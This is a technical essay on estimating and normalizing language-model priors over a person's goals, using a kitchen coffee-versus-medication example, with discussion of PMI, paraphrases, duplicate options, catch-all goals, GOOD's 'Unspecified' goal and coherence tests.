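Normalized PMI scores give coffee a prior of only 0.27, which is worse than the 0.45 from the raw string scores. Medication scores higher because it is four times as common at 7 a.m. as at other hours, although coffee is still the more common goal. Multiplying by the base rates restores 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for medication, but the base rates must come from another source. If the designer uses the string scores at any hour as base rates, the product for coffee is 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30, which again depends on how the goal is worded. A survey of what people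 do in kitchens could supply the base rates, and PMI could then adapt them to each hour.

Losing the base rate matters less in a quiz, where an answer is no more likely to be right because it is common for other questions. Even in a quiz, though, PMI gives an artificially low score to any answer that is popular under the model, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) note in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. In a goal prior, PMI would therefore score the common goals too low.

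PMI is now mostly obsolete for quizzes too. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it still helped when the prompt didn't show the answer options, but usually hurt the strongest models when the prompt did. It lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, from 64% to 54% on exam questions with lettered options.

PMI doesn't fully remove the effect of wording either. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), Janeiro, Videau and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had seen the same facts. On school science questions, the English model led by 5.3 percentage points with raw string scores, 4.4 with PMI, and 8.0 with scores averaged over tokens. When the models wrote their own answers, the Spanish model led by only 0.1 points.

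### How much competition there can be

Wiegreffe and colleagues defined the amount of surface-form competition as the probability that the listed wordings lose to their synonyms:

competition = Σ [P(all wordings of the goal | situation) − P(listed wording | situation)]

where the sum runs over the listed goals. In the kitchen example, this is (0.60 − 0.30) + (0.40 − 0.36) = 0.34. Nobody can list every wording of a real goal, but the total can't exceed the probability that falls outside the list. If r is one minus the sum of the listed string scores, competition is at most r.

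This also shows that competition can't change the top choice when r is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores. For example, if "whirlpool bath" scores 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, then r is 0.10. Even if all of r belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would only reach 0.45. In the kitchen, r is 0.34 and the gap is 0.06, so competition might change the top choice.

A goal prior needs more protection than this, because Bayes' rule uses all the probabilities. Suppose "make coffee" scores 0.70 and "take medication" 0.05, which leaves r at 0.25. The gap of 0.65 makes coffee safe as the top choice. But medication's true probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.30, and the difference matters once the person reaches for a glass:

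| Where the remaining 0.25 belongs | Prior for coffee | Posterior for coffee after the reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, and the scores normalized | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Other wordings of coffee | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Other wordings of medication | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Coffee is the most probable goal before the reach in every row, but in the last row medication is the most probable goal after it. A small r keeps the prior accurate for common goals, because each goal's probability lies between its string score and that score plus r. If r is 0.01, a score of 0.60 is nearly exact, but a goal with a score of 0.001 could have a probability eleven times that.

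Wiegreffe and colleagues found that r is close to one when the prompt contains only a question. On exam questions with no worked examples, the listed answers received between 0.7% and 2.7% of the probability, depending on the model. With lettered options and one worked example, their share rose above 97% for all six models. Accuracy did not always improve, however. When the prompt included one worked example, adding lettered options raised accuracy from 48% to 65% for text-davinci-003 but lowered it for OPT 30B, a base model, from 34% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

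Most of the rise came from showing the model the list. Showing the options without the question put an average of 67% of the probability on them, and adding the question contributed only about 3 points more. A small r under such a prompt therefore indicates that the model has picked up the answer format, but it isn't evidence that the model has divided the probability correctly among the goals.

### Comparing the remedies

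The most direct remedy is to generate paraphrases of each goal and add up their string scores. The sum is always too low because no list of paraphrases is complete, but normalization corrects for this if the program finds the same fraction of each goal's probability. If it instead finds 80% for coffee and 95% for medication, the sums are 0.48 and 0.38, and coffee's prior is 0.56 instead of 0.60.

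Each paraphrase also needs its closing full stop, just as a single string does when it is scored. Without the full stops, the program counts "make coffee and toast" twice, once on its own and once as part of "make coffee". Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that string scores can't add up to more than one if no string is the beginning of another.

Janeiro and colleagues instead score each answer by its most probable wording. In their method, ParaEval, Claude Opus 4.6 writes five paraphrases of each answer. In a version of the test with better prompts, this reduced the gap between the smallest English and Spanish models on the science questions from 2.3 points to 0.3.

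A goal's prior should be the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, because Bayes' rule needs the goal's total probability. The most common wording alone gives that total multiplied by the wording's share of it. "Make coffee" may already be the most common wording for coffee, in which case scoring only that wording leaves the prior at 0.45. Janeiro and colleagues used the maximum because they wanted to test whether a model has learned a fact in any form. They argued that a sum or an average would test whether it handles all the phrasings. That is fair for an average, but a sum can be high because of a single wording.

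In their experiments, short, standard phrases generally scored higher than longer descriptions, as "streak test" did over a description of dragging a mineral across a tile. In the smallest English model, better wordings raised the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, which suggests that awkward phrasing had made the wrong answers easier to rule out. A designer who expects the person to want coffee might introduce the same bias into a list of goals by writing "make coffee" next to "ingest prescribed medication".

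Another remedy is to divide each string score by the wording's estimated share of the answers that express the same goal. If 31 of 58 sampled coffee answers say "make coffee", the estimated share is 0.53, and a string score of 0.31 becomes 0.58. This doesn't help with a common goal, because the same samples already give an estimate of 58% for it. It could help with a rare goal such as "look for candles", because the program can ask for many wordings of it without waiting for it to come up by chance. But the request has to name the goal, and the model may copy that name, which would distort the estimated share. An estimate that is half the true share doubles the goal's score. There is little direct evidence on how well this method works.

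| Method | Score for coffee | Score for medication | Prior for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed wording | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| PMI | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| Best paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Sum of paraphrases (80% and 95% found) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Division by share (0.45 estimated for coffee instead of 0.50) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| All wordings | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Lettered options take the wording's share out of the score, but the result still depends on how the list describes the goals.

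Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning estimates the last row of the table. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this approach in 2023 to measure a model's uncertainty, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues, who describe its estimates as noisy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each of many trivia and mathematics questions, had a program group them into meaning classes, and compared the largest class's share of the answers with how often that class was right. Base models were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. If wording had distorted the probabilities of the classes, calibration should have differed between the two styles.

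Their explanation applies the argument about the training penalty to meanings. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its penalty by making every wording of that meaning slightly less probable. Pretraining should produce this improvement if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to express each meaning. That seems plausible for "At 7 a.m. she went into the kitchen to", but less so when the model has to reason first. The base models did lose their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step.

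The questions had one right answer each, so the experiments don't test whether the class probabilities match the shares of people with different goals. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) also measures calibration on meaning classes, and uses separate samples for selecting a class and for evaluation. This is sensible because the most common class in a small sample is often overrepresented by chance.

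Sampling and grouping is the best-supported remedy for common goals. Adding the string scores of several paraphrases is more practical for goals too rare to turn up in a sample, as long as the designer puts equal effort into finding paraphrases of each goal.

### Goals listed twice

Showing the model a list of goals creates a different problem, because the list may contain the same goal in two wordings. These duplicates are easy to miss when a language model writes the list or when goals are free text, as in GOOD.

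Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the effect of adding a reworded option. They used requests such as messages from bank customers, where each option describes a goal the person might have. They gave a system the right option and its strongest rival, then added a paraphrase of the rival. Ideally, the right option would keep its probability and the two versions of the rival would share the rest.

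They compared three systems. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of text. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then normalizes the scores. The third system puts all the options in a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a base model, and uses the string score of each option's name. The last column below shows the effect each system's average change in log-odds would have in a kitchen where coffee has a prior of 0.6 and the list names medication twice.

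| System | Change in log-odds against the duplicated option | Resulting prior for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.60 |
| Jev | −0.11 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, string scores | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kev-4B | −0.56 | 0.46 |
| Full double counting | −0.69 | 0.43 |

Jev came close to the ideal for the right option, but it gave the paraphrase only about a third of the rival's total instead of half. In the Qwen model, adding any option, even an unrelated one, typically changed the odds between the original two by a factor of two to three. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option almost removed the influence of the list but lowered Jev's accuracy by 8.7 points.

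Adding more duplicates distorts the probabilities more. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) gives an example in which a customer asks about the fees on a credit card. Laya-421M, a small decision model, gave the right option a probability of 0.91, but this fell to 0.17 after five paraphrases of an irrelevant option, finding a cash machine, were added.

Ahmmed and Tuhin correct for repeated wordings by dividing each option's weight by its effective number of near-copies, which a program estimates from the similarity of the model's internal representations. Six exact copies each get a sixth of their former weight, so together they count once. In a model that scores options separately, the correction raised accuracy from 57% to 74% when five paraphrases had been added. In Laya-421M, which processes all the options together, it fixed none of the 32 answers that the copies had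 turned from right to wrong, because the copies had already altered the other options' scores.

Relying on similarity between goals is also risky. "Make coffee" and "make tea" may have similar representations, but they are separate goals, and each should keep its full weight. It is safer to merge duplicates before asking the model anything.

### Goals split into parts

Splitting a goal into narrower ones may also raise its total stated probability. Support theory, which Amos Tversky developed in the 1990s, describes this effect in people. According to *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013), people's estimates for the parts of an event typically add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and the excess grows as the parts get narrower. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) shows that random noise in people's estimates could produce this pattern.

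For example, suppose a model gives medication a probability of 0.4 when asked about it as a whole. It might give tablets, cough syrup and vitamins 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 when asked about each separately, which add up to 0.5. If coffee stays at 0.6, normalization lowers its prior to about 0.55. The same thing can happen with the separate queries that worked better for Nafar and colleagues.

Listing the parts of an event within a single question, which psychologists call unpacking, can also raise the event's judged probability. But it can lower that probability when a listed part is unlikely. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which people gave a lower probability to death from disease when the question split it into pneumonia (an unlikely cause) and other diseases.

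Language models only partly follow the human pattern. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. Both systems were asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was "either Y or Z". The last two questions describe the same event, and support theory predicts a higher probability for the one that names Y and Z. Both systems instead gave that wording a lower probability, by 0.05 for Jev and 0.06 for the Qwen model's token probabilities. When the three labels were asked about separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, exceeding 1 as people's do, but the Qwen model's token probabilities added up to only 0.71.

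This is weak evidence about goals because every question in the experiment began by defining all three labels, so naming Y and Z added no new information. When the person is in a kitchen, the word "candles" might introduce a goal that the model would otherwise have left out. Li, He and Li also didn't ask the model to state probabilities for the "either Y or Z" questions, so the effect of unpacking on stated goal priors is still unknown.

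A program can avoid some of these errors if it asks the model only about separate goals and adds the probabilities itself. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tests this on models that choose between options about images. When an option combines several others, a program replaces the model's probability for it with the sum of the others' probabilities. This improved accuracy and calibration, but it only works if the combined option names its members, as "make coffee or tea" does and "make a hot drink" doesn't.

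### How finely to distinguish goals

Sampling partly avoids the splitting problem. If 58 of 100 sampled answers mention coffee, dividing them into espresso and filter coffee leaves the total at 58. But someone still has to decide which differences in meaning count. The usual grouping rule separates "make coffee for her sister" from "make coffee", while a looser one might put both under "make breakfast".

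Nakkiran and colleagues' theory allows any grouping, and they note that a model can be calibrated under one grouping and not under another, so no set of meaning classes is the only correct one. A reasonable choice is to separate goals only when the system would help differently with each. For example, a robot that only fetches a mug can treat both kinds of coffee as one goal, but a robot that also carries the mug to someone has to separate them. Fu and colleagues settle the level of detail in advance by writing every goal as an action and an object.

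Vague answers cause more trouble. Suppose 50 of 100 answers say "make coffee", 20 say "make tea", 10 say "get a drink" and 20 say "take medication". "Get a drink" doesn't imply coffee, so the usual rule puts it in its own class. That class overlaps with coffee and tea, but Bayes' rule requires mutually exclusive goals. The program could divide the 10 vague answers in the same proportion as the specific ones, which gives coffee about 57 and tea about 23. This assumes that people who want tea are as likely to be vague as people who want coffee. It is better to ask the model, in the same conversation, which drink the person wanted.

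### A test that could settle the question

The experiments so far mostly measure whether a model picks the right answer, which shows little about the rest of the distribution. Janeiro and colleagues' approach of training models on controlled text could provide a better test. A researcher could train small base models on stories about kitchens in which 60% of the characters want coffee and 40% want medication, and in which there are ten common wordings for coffee but only one for medication. Other stories would vary the hour, the base rates and the number of wordings. The researcher would then know the correct prior for each situation exactly.

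The researcher would apply each remedy to the same list of goals, then reword a goal, list it twice or split it in two. They would measure the total variation distance from the correct prior and how far the prior moves when only the list changes. The second measurement isn't enough by itself, since equal priors never change when a goal is reworded, even if they are wrong. If the analysis above is right, PMI should do worst when base rates differ, and scoring the best paraphrase should fail when one goal has many more wordings than another. Summing paraphrases should fail when the program finds more of them for some goals than for others. Grouped samples should come closest to the correct prior for common goals but miss the rare ones.

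Small base models can't answer questions about probabilities, so stated probabilities would need a separate test on large models. Researchers could ask several hundred people why they last went into their kitchen at a given hour and sort the answers by goal by hand. They would then ask the models to estimate the share of people with each goal, using several wordings and several ways of splitting each goal.

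## Making the numbers add up over a set of goals

Once a program has a number for each goal on a list, it usually divides each number by the total:

P(goal i | situation) = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Here sᵢ can be a string score, a stated probability or a count. The results always sum to one, but they can only be right if the goals are mutually exclusive and the list is complete.

Forecasters can meet both conditions by choosing suitable questions. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) prompts the model to give probabilities for exactly the listed outcomes and forbids it to invent others. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a forecasting agent, gives the example of a football match, which can end in a win for either team or a draw. The rules of football guarantee that this list is complete, but no rule guarantees a complete list of the reasons a person might walk into a kitchen.

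### Overlapping and nested goals

Suppose a program asks four separate questions about what a person wants to do in the kitchen at 7 a.m.:

| Goal | Stated probability | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Make breakfast | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Take medication | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Make toast | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.00 |

The four original answers may all be right, because a person can want both coffee and medication, and "make breakfast" includes "make toast". When people can have several goals at once, the sum of the probabilities is the average number of listed goals per person, which need not equal one. Dividing coffee's probability by this sum gives coffee's share of all the listed goals that people have. That is neither the probability that a person wants coffee nor the probability that coffee is their main goal.

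The mistake gets worse once the person acts. This example includes only coffee and medication, and assumes that wanting one is independent of wanting the other. The likelihoods below are invented.

| What the person wants | Prior | Likelihood of reaching for a glass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.140 |
| Coffee only | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.084 |
| Medication only | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.084 |
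| Neither | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.054 |

After the reach, the probability that the person wants coffee is (0.140 + 0.084) / 0.362, or 0.62, which is the number a robot needs when deciding whether to switch on the coffee machine. If the program instead divides 0.7 and 0.4 by their total and treats the goals as mutually exclusive, it gets 0.33.

The separate answers don't determine this table. If the probabilities are 0.7 for coffee and 0.4 for medication, anywhere from 10% to 40% of people could want both, so the program has to query the model about combinations. Ten goals have 1,024 combinations, so this is practical only for short lists. The alternative is to ask what the person *mainly* wants, as in the earlier prompt about 100 people. This makes the goals mutually exclusive, but the prior then contains no information about second goals. Nested goals are easier. If everyone who makes toast is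 making breakfast, and the probabilities are 0.3 for toast and 0.5 for breakfast, then the probability of breakfast without toast is 0.2.

The meaning of a total of 1.9 depends on the question. If the program asked whether the person wants each thing, the excess over 1 shows that the person may want more than one of them, and dividing by the total loses that information. If the program asked whether each thing is the main goal, the excess is an error, and dividing by the total is one possible way to correct it.

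### Correcting totals that are wrong

Dividing by the total assumes that every answer is too high by the same factor, but people's errors follow a different pattern. Support theory describes estimates that add up to more than one, which happens only on longer lists. According to *Surprisingly Rational*, people's estimates for two complementary events add up to about one on average.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found similar errors in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and asked separately for the probability of each event and of several combinations. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

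P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

How far a sum strayed from zero depended on whether it had more added terms than subtracted ones. This would happen if each answer were pulled towards one half:

answer = (1 − w) × p + w / 2

where p is the model's underlying probability and w is the strength of the pull. For K exclusive goals that make up a complete list, the answers then add up to 1 + w(K/2 − 1). That is exactly one for two goals and more than one for longer lists.

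With four goals the total is 1 + w, so a total of 1.9 would need w = 0.9, which would put every answer between 0.45 and 0.55. The answers in the kitchen example range from 0.3 to 0.7, so a pull towards one half can't be the whole explanation.

For a smaller excess, the choice of correction matters. Suppose a program asks about four possible main goals, and the answers total 1.2:

| Main goal | Answer | Divide by the total | Subtract 0.05 from each | Undo a pull of w = 0.2 |
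|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Take medication | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feed the cat | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Find the car keys | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. Dividing each probability by the total gives a coherent set, but not always a closer one. If the person turns out to want coffee, the original answers have a total squared error of 0.421 over the four goals. Dividing raises it to 0.459, while subtracting 0.05 from each answer lowers it to 0.411. As long as one of the four goals is right, subtracting lowers the error by the same amount whichever it is. But it can push the probability of a rare goal to zero or below.

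The models that Zhu and Griffiths tested are now old, and newer systems don't share a single pattern. In the three-label test by Li and colleagues, Jev's separate answers added up to more than one, but Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities added up to less. A pull towards one half can't explain the Qwen result, because with three labels it would push the total above one. The probabilities that the Qwen model stated added up to about 1.03 per text on average, but the total was about 0.91 on pairs of sentences and 1.22 on medical research questions.

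Rescaling the separate answers also did not reproduce the answer each system gave when one question listed all three labels. After rescaling, Jev's separate answers differed from its single answer by 0.096 per label on average, slightly more than before. For the Qwen model's token probabilities, the gap shrank from 0.131 to 0.085. Li and colleagues therefore advise against treating separate yes/no answers as a distribution.

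Asking for the whole list at once is safer, but the program still has to check that the probabilities add up to one. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Wang and Stengel-Eskin in which models listed several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the confidences often added up to more than one.

### Goals missing from the list

Suppose 45% of people in the kitchen mainly want coffee, 30% want medication and 25% want to feed the cat. If the designer leaves feeding the cat off the list, normalization gives coffee 0.60 and medication 0.40, dividing the missing 25% between them in proportion to their original shares. Coffee is still 1.5 times as probable as medication, so the omission doesn't affect a system that only has to choose between those two.

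The omission matters when the person picks up a tin of cat food. If someone who wants coffee would do that with probability 0.001 and someone who wants medication with probability 0.002, Bayes' rule gives medication a posterior of 0.57. The posteriors sum to one even though neither goal explains the action. The total before division is only 0.0014, which is a sign of the problem, but a program that keeps only the normalized numbers discards that total.

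The usual remedy is to add a catch-all goal, which stands for everything not on the list. Statisticians argued about this idea in an exchange published in 1962 and reproduced in *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015). Leonard Savage proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". George Barnard objected that if "something else" is true of a penny, nobody knows how probable heads is. Dennis Lindley replied that a posterior is conditional on the hypotheses people have thought of. Barnard answered that probabilities conditional on different lists can't be compared.

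Barnard's objection still applies. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which averages over different views of consciousness, leaves out an "unknown theory" because its authors didn't know what prior to give it or what it would predict. A catch-all goal needs both a prior and a likelihood, and GOOD supplies the likelihood in an unusual way.

### GOOD and its "Unspecified" goal

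*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOOD, a method for assistants that talk with a person while shopping for groceries or handling objects in a simulated home. The list of possible goals can grow and shrink during the conversation.

The list of goals starts with a single entry, "Unspecified". In each round the assistant asks a question and the person answers. For each goal on the list, the program then has a language model play a person with that goal, and reads the probability the model gives to the actual person's words. If the person says "I'd like something sweet", those words should be more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

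For the "Unspecified" entry, the model plays a person without being told any goal. If the person's words are most probable under this entry, none of the listed goals explains them well, so the program asks a language model to propose new ones. This would happen if the person said "I'd like something refreshing" and the list held only cocoa and noodles. The program also removes goals that a language model judges irrelevant or that have ranked last for too many rounds. It then scores the revised list again and acts on the top few goals. If "Unspecified" still ranks first, the program takes no action and continues the conversation.

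Ma and colleagues normalize the scores across goals. If π(u, g) is the probability of utterance u when the model plays a person with goal g, they define

P(u | g) = π(u, g) / Σ π(u, h)

with the sum running over all goals h on the list. This is not a probability distribution over utterances. For a fixed goal, a real likelihood has to sum to one over everything the person might say, whereas this quantity sums to one over the goals for a single utterance. With two goals, a remark that fits both equally well, such as "Good morning", gets 0.5 under each. Three such remarks already bring the total for one goal to 1.5.

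Within one round the error is harmless. The denominator is the same for every goal, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and the posterior is correct. It stops cancelling if a program combines values computed over different lists. Suppose it scores cocoa and noodles, adds cake, and scores only the newcomer over the longer list. With equal priors, the result would be:

| Goal | Probability of the utterance | Normalized value | Resulting posterior | Correct posterior |
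|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 0.020 | 0.80 (old list) | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Noodles | 0.005 | 0.20 (old list) | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Cake | 0.025 | 0.50 (new list) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Cocoa ends up with a higher probability than cake, although cake fits the utterance best. GOOD avoids this by rescoring every goal after it changes the list. A system that carries values over from earlier rounds should store the raw probabilities π and score each new goal on the earlier utterances too.

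The published pseudocode has no step that sets a prior, so GOOD in effect treats all goals on the list as equally probable before it considers any evidence. The prior for "unspecified" therefore depends only on how many other goals are listed. It is 1/2 with one other goal and 1/21 with twenty.

Ma and colleagues tested the scoring step on multiple-choice questions, using four rewordings of each of the five options as the goals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranked a rewording of the right option first 94.4% of the time. Adding "Unspecified" to the list lowered this to 93.2%, so the extra entry does little harm when the right goal is present. The test doesn't show whether "Unspecified" ranks first when the right goal is absent, as it is meant to. In full conversations with simulated users, human raters preferred GOOD's results to those of a version that asked a model for the most likely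 goal, but did not rate them significantly better than those of a version that worked from the conversation without tracking goals.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that handles overlapping goals by making each hypothesis a set of goals, such as a cake that is vanilla, serves 12 people and contains no dairy. A language model compares the sets in pairs, and each set's score is based on how often it wins. Two sets can both win 90% of their comparisons, so the scores rank the sets but are not a prior.

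On 30 questions, this ranking method chose the right answer every time when the list was guaranteed to include it. When a model had to generate the list, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for every other method. A model that answered directly from the question reached only 37%, so the questions were hard to answer without options. For goals too, a ranking method can find the right one only if it is on the list.

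### How much probability a catch-all should get

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), which models physicists' confidence in a theory of particles, gives unknown explanations a modest probability based on experience in similar contexts. For goals, a designer can measure how often people's answers are missing from the list. If researchers ask 200 people why they went into the kitchen and 18 give a reason that isn't on the list, the catch-all should get about 0.09. When the list comes from sampling the model, Good-Turing coverage gives a starting value, but it only estimates the probability of goals the model could generate that the sample missed. It doesn't account for goals people have that the model wouldn't generate.

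The next table shows the effect of different amounts. The listed goals are coffee and medication, in a ratio of 3 to 2. The catch-all gives each of 20 possible actions a probability of 0.05.

| Prior for the catch-all | Its posterior after the person picks up cat food | Posterior for medication after the person reaches for a glass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
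| 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Giving the catch-all a prior of 0.10 barely lowers the posterior of a listed goal that explains the action, and the catch-all correctly gets most of the probability when no listed goal does. Setting the prior too low is therefore a more serious mistake than setting it too high, at least for a system that asks the person when it is uncertain. But the posterior depends on the catch-all's prior multiplied by its likelihood, so a badly chosen likelihood distorts the result as much as a badly chosen prior.

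GOOD's idea of playing a person with no stated goal could provide a better likelihood than an equal split. Such a person isn't quite a catch-all, however, because they might want something on the list. If the model's words for this person average over all goals, then the probability that the real goal is missing is

P(unlisted | u) = 1 − Σ P(g) × π(u, g) / π(u, no stated goal)

with the sum over the listed goals. Suppose coffee has a prior of 0.54 and medication 0.36. The person's words have a probability of 2 in a million from someone who wants coffee, 1 in a million from someone who wants medication, and 10 in a million from someone with no stated goal. The listed goals account for 0.54 × 2 + 0.36 × 1 = 1.44 of the 10, so the probability that the goal is missing is 0.86. If the program instead used 10 in a million as the likelihood of a catch-all with a prior of 0.10, it would get 0.41.

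No one seems to have tested this formula on goals, and it fails if the model's numbers are inconsistent. For example, if the model gave a total of 10 but attributed 12 to the listed goals, the result would be negative.

A newly proposed goal should take its prior probability from the catch-all, which leaves the ratios between the old goals unchanged. As with sampled goals, the size of that prior has to come from a prompt that leaves out the person's behaviour. Adding hypotheses along the way can also break the usual guarantee that a Bayesian learner converges on the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that one rule for adding them, by Wenmackers and Romeijn, loses this guarantee, and offers a different rule that keeps a version of it.

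### Coherence when the goal is hidden

The formula for a missing goal relies on the law of total probability. For an action X and a complete list of exclusive goals g, the law is

P(X) = Σ P(g) × P(X | g)

A goal is a hidden variable that influences what a person does and that an observer can only infer. In the original kitchen example, with priors of 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for medication, the probability that the person reaches for a glass should be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. If a model that gave those four numbers also estimates that 55% of people would reach for a glass, its answers conflict. With the same likelihoods, 55% would require a prior of 0.3 for coffee. Normalizing the priors wouldn't reveal the conflict, because 0.6 and 0.4 already sum to one.

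Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven frontier models on this law. For each item, Potash gave a model some records and asked about an event that depended on something the records didn't state. In one item, three sources had reported on whether a textile plant would close, and the hidden variable was whether one of them, a newspaper, was careful or careless. The correct probabilities were 0.258 for careful and 0.742 for careless. The plant would close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper was careful and 0.374 if it was careless. The average of these two, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.307, the correct answer when a model is asked directly how likely the plant is to close. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so that no answer could influence another.

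Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other numbers. The gap is in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap in the table is an estimate of the gap that would remain without the random effect of wording, based on items that Potash asked in three versions.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
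|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap gives more weight to a few large errors, so it can exceed the average gap, as it does for DeepSeek. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Averaging over several wordings would help GLM much more than Gemini, although their average gaps are the same.

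Every model gave probabilities for the hidden states that summed to about one, with a typical error of 0.02 or less. Rescaling them to sum to exactly one reduced the average gap by only 0.004 to 0.07. The errors arose when the models had to reason through the hidden variable, mostly when the records described probabilities in words or linked several claims. A model could therefore give a goal prior that sums to exactly one and still predict actions that don't fit it.

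The kitchen example resembles one of the easier kinds of item, in which an engineer's notes used words such as "rare" and "usually" to describe three possible pump faults. Six of the seven models had average gaps of 0.04 to 0.11 on those items. But the notes listed every possible fault, and nobody can list every goal a person might have.

A large gap is also a useful warning, because in every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth. But the gap doesn't show which number to correct. Gemini's direct answer was usually the worse one, while DeepSeek's largest errors were in the probabilities of the hidden states, which correspond to the goal prior.

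### Why no goal should have a prior of zero

The program has to replace any zeros before it applies Bayes' rule, because a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. Suppose a model gives coffee 0.7, medication 0.3 and looking for candles 0. The person then opens the candle drawer, which someone looking for candles would do with probability 0.8 and anyone else with probability 0.001. If the program hasn't replaced the zero, the probability that the person is looking for candles is still 0.

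One repair is a floor: the program raises every prior below some minimum to that minimum and then normalizes. Another is to mix the prior with an equal split over the K listed goals:

new prior = (1 − λ) × old prior + λ / K

With λ = 0.06 and three goals, the priors become 0.678, 0.302 and 0.02. If the person then opens the candle drawer, the probability of candles rises to 0.94. Adding pseudocounts to observed frequencies is a form of mixing in which λ shrinks as the data grow.

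The minimum probability determines how much evidence it takes to make a neglected goal likely. Opening the drawer multiplies the odds that the person is looking for candles by 800. With a minimum of one in a million, the posterior is still only 0.0008. A second, equally telling action would raise it to 0.39 and a third to 0.998, but the person has probably found the candles by then.

Mixing works better than a floor for long lists. Suppose the list has 100 goals, with 0.6 for coffee, 0.4 for medication and zero for the other 98. A floor of 0.01 adds 0.98 in total, which cuts coffee to 0.30 after normalization. Mixing with λ = 0.05 leaves coffee at 0.57 and raises each of the 98 goals to 0.0005, because the equal split has a total weight of 0.05 however long the list is. The equal split still depends on how the designer divides up the goals, but this matters little when λ is small.

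A prompt can also help, as in *AlphaBet*, whose instructions forbid a probability of 0 or 1 unless the outcome is truly impossible or certain. In the test by Li and colleagues, Jev's yes/no answers stayed within the range from 0.01 to 0.99, which amounts to a built-in floor, though probably one too high for rare goals. The weight cap used by Fu and colleagues similarly protects the other goals during updating. None of these measures helps a goal that isn't on the list, so an open list also needs a catch-all.

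### Testing a normalized prior

Normalization makes any set of numbers sum to one, so a designer has to check the total before normalizing. The designer can ask the model separately for the probability of each main goal, including the catch-all, and repeat this with lists of two, four and eight goals that cover the same possibilities. It is a good sign if the totals stay near one. If they grow as the list gets longer, this suggests that the answers are biased upwards, and dividing by the total would then give rare goals too much probability.

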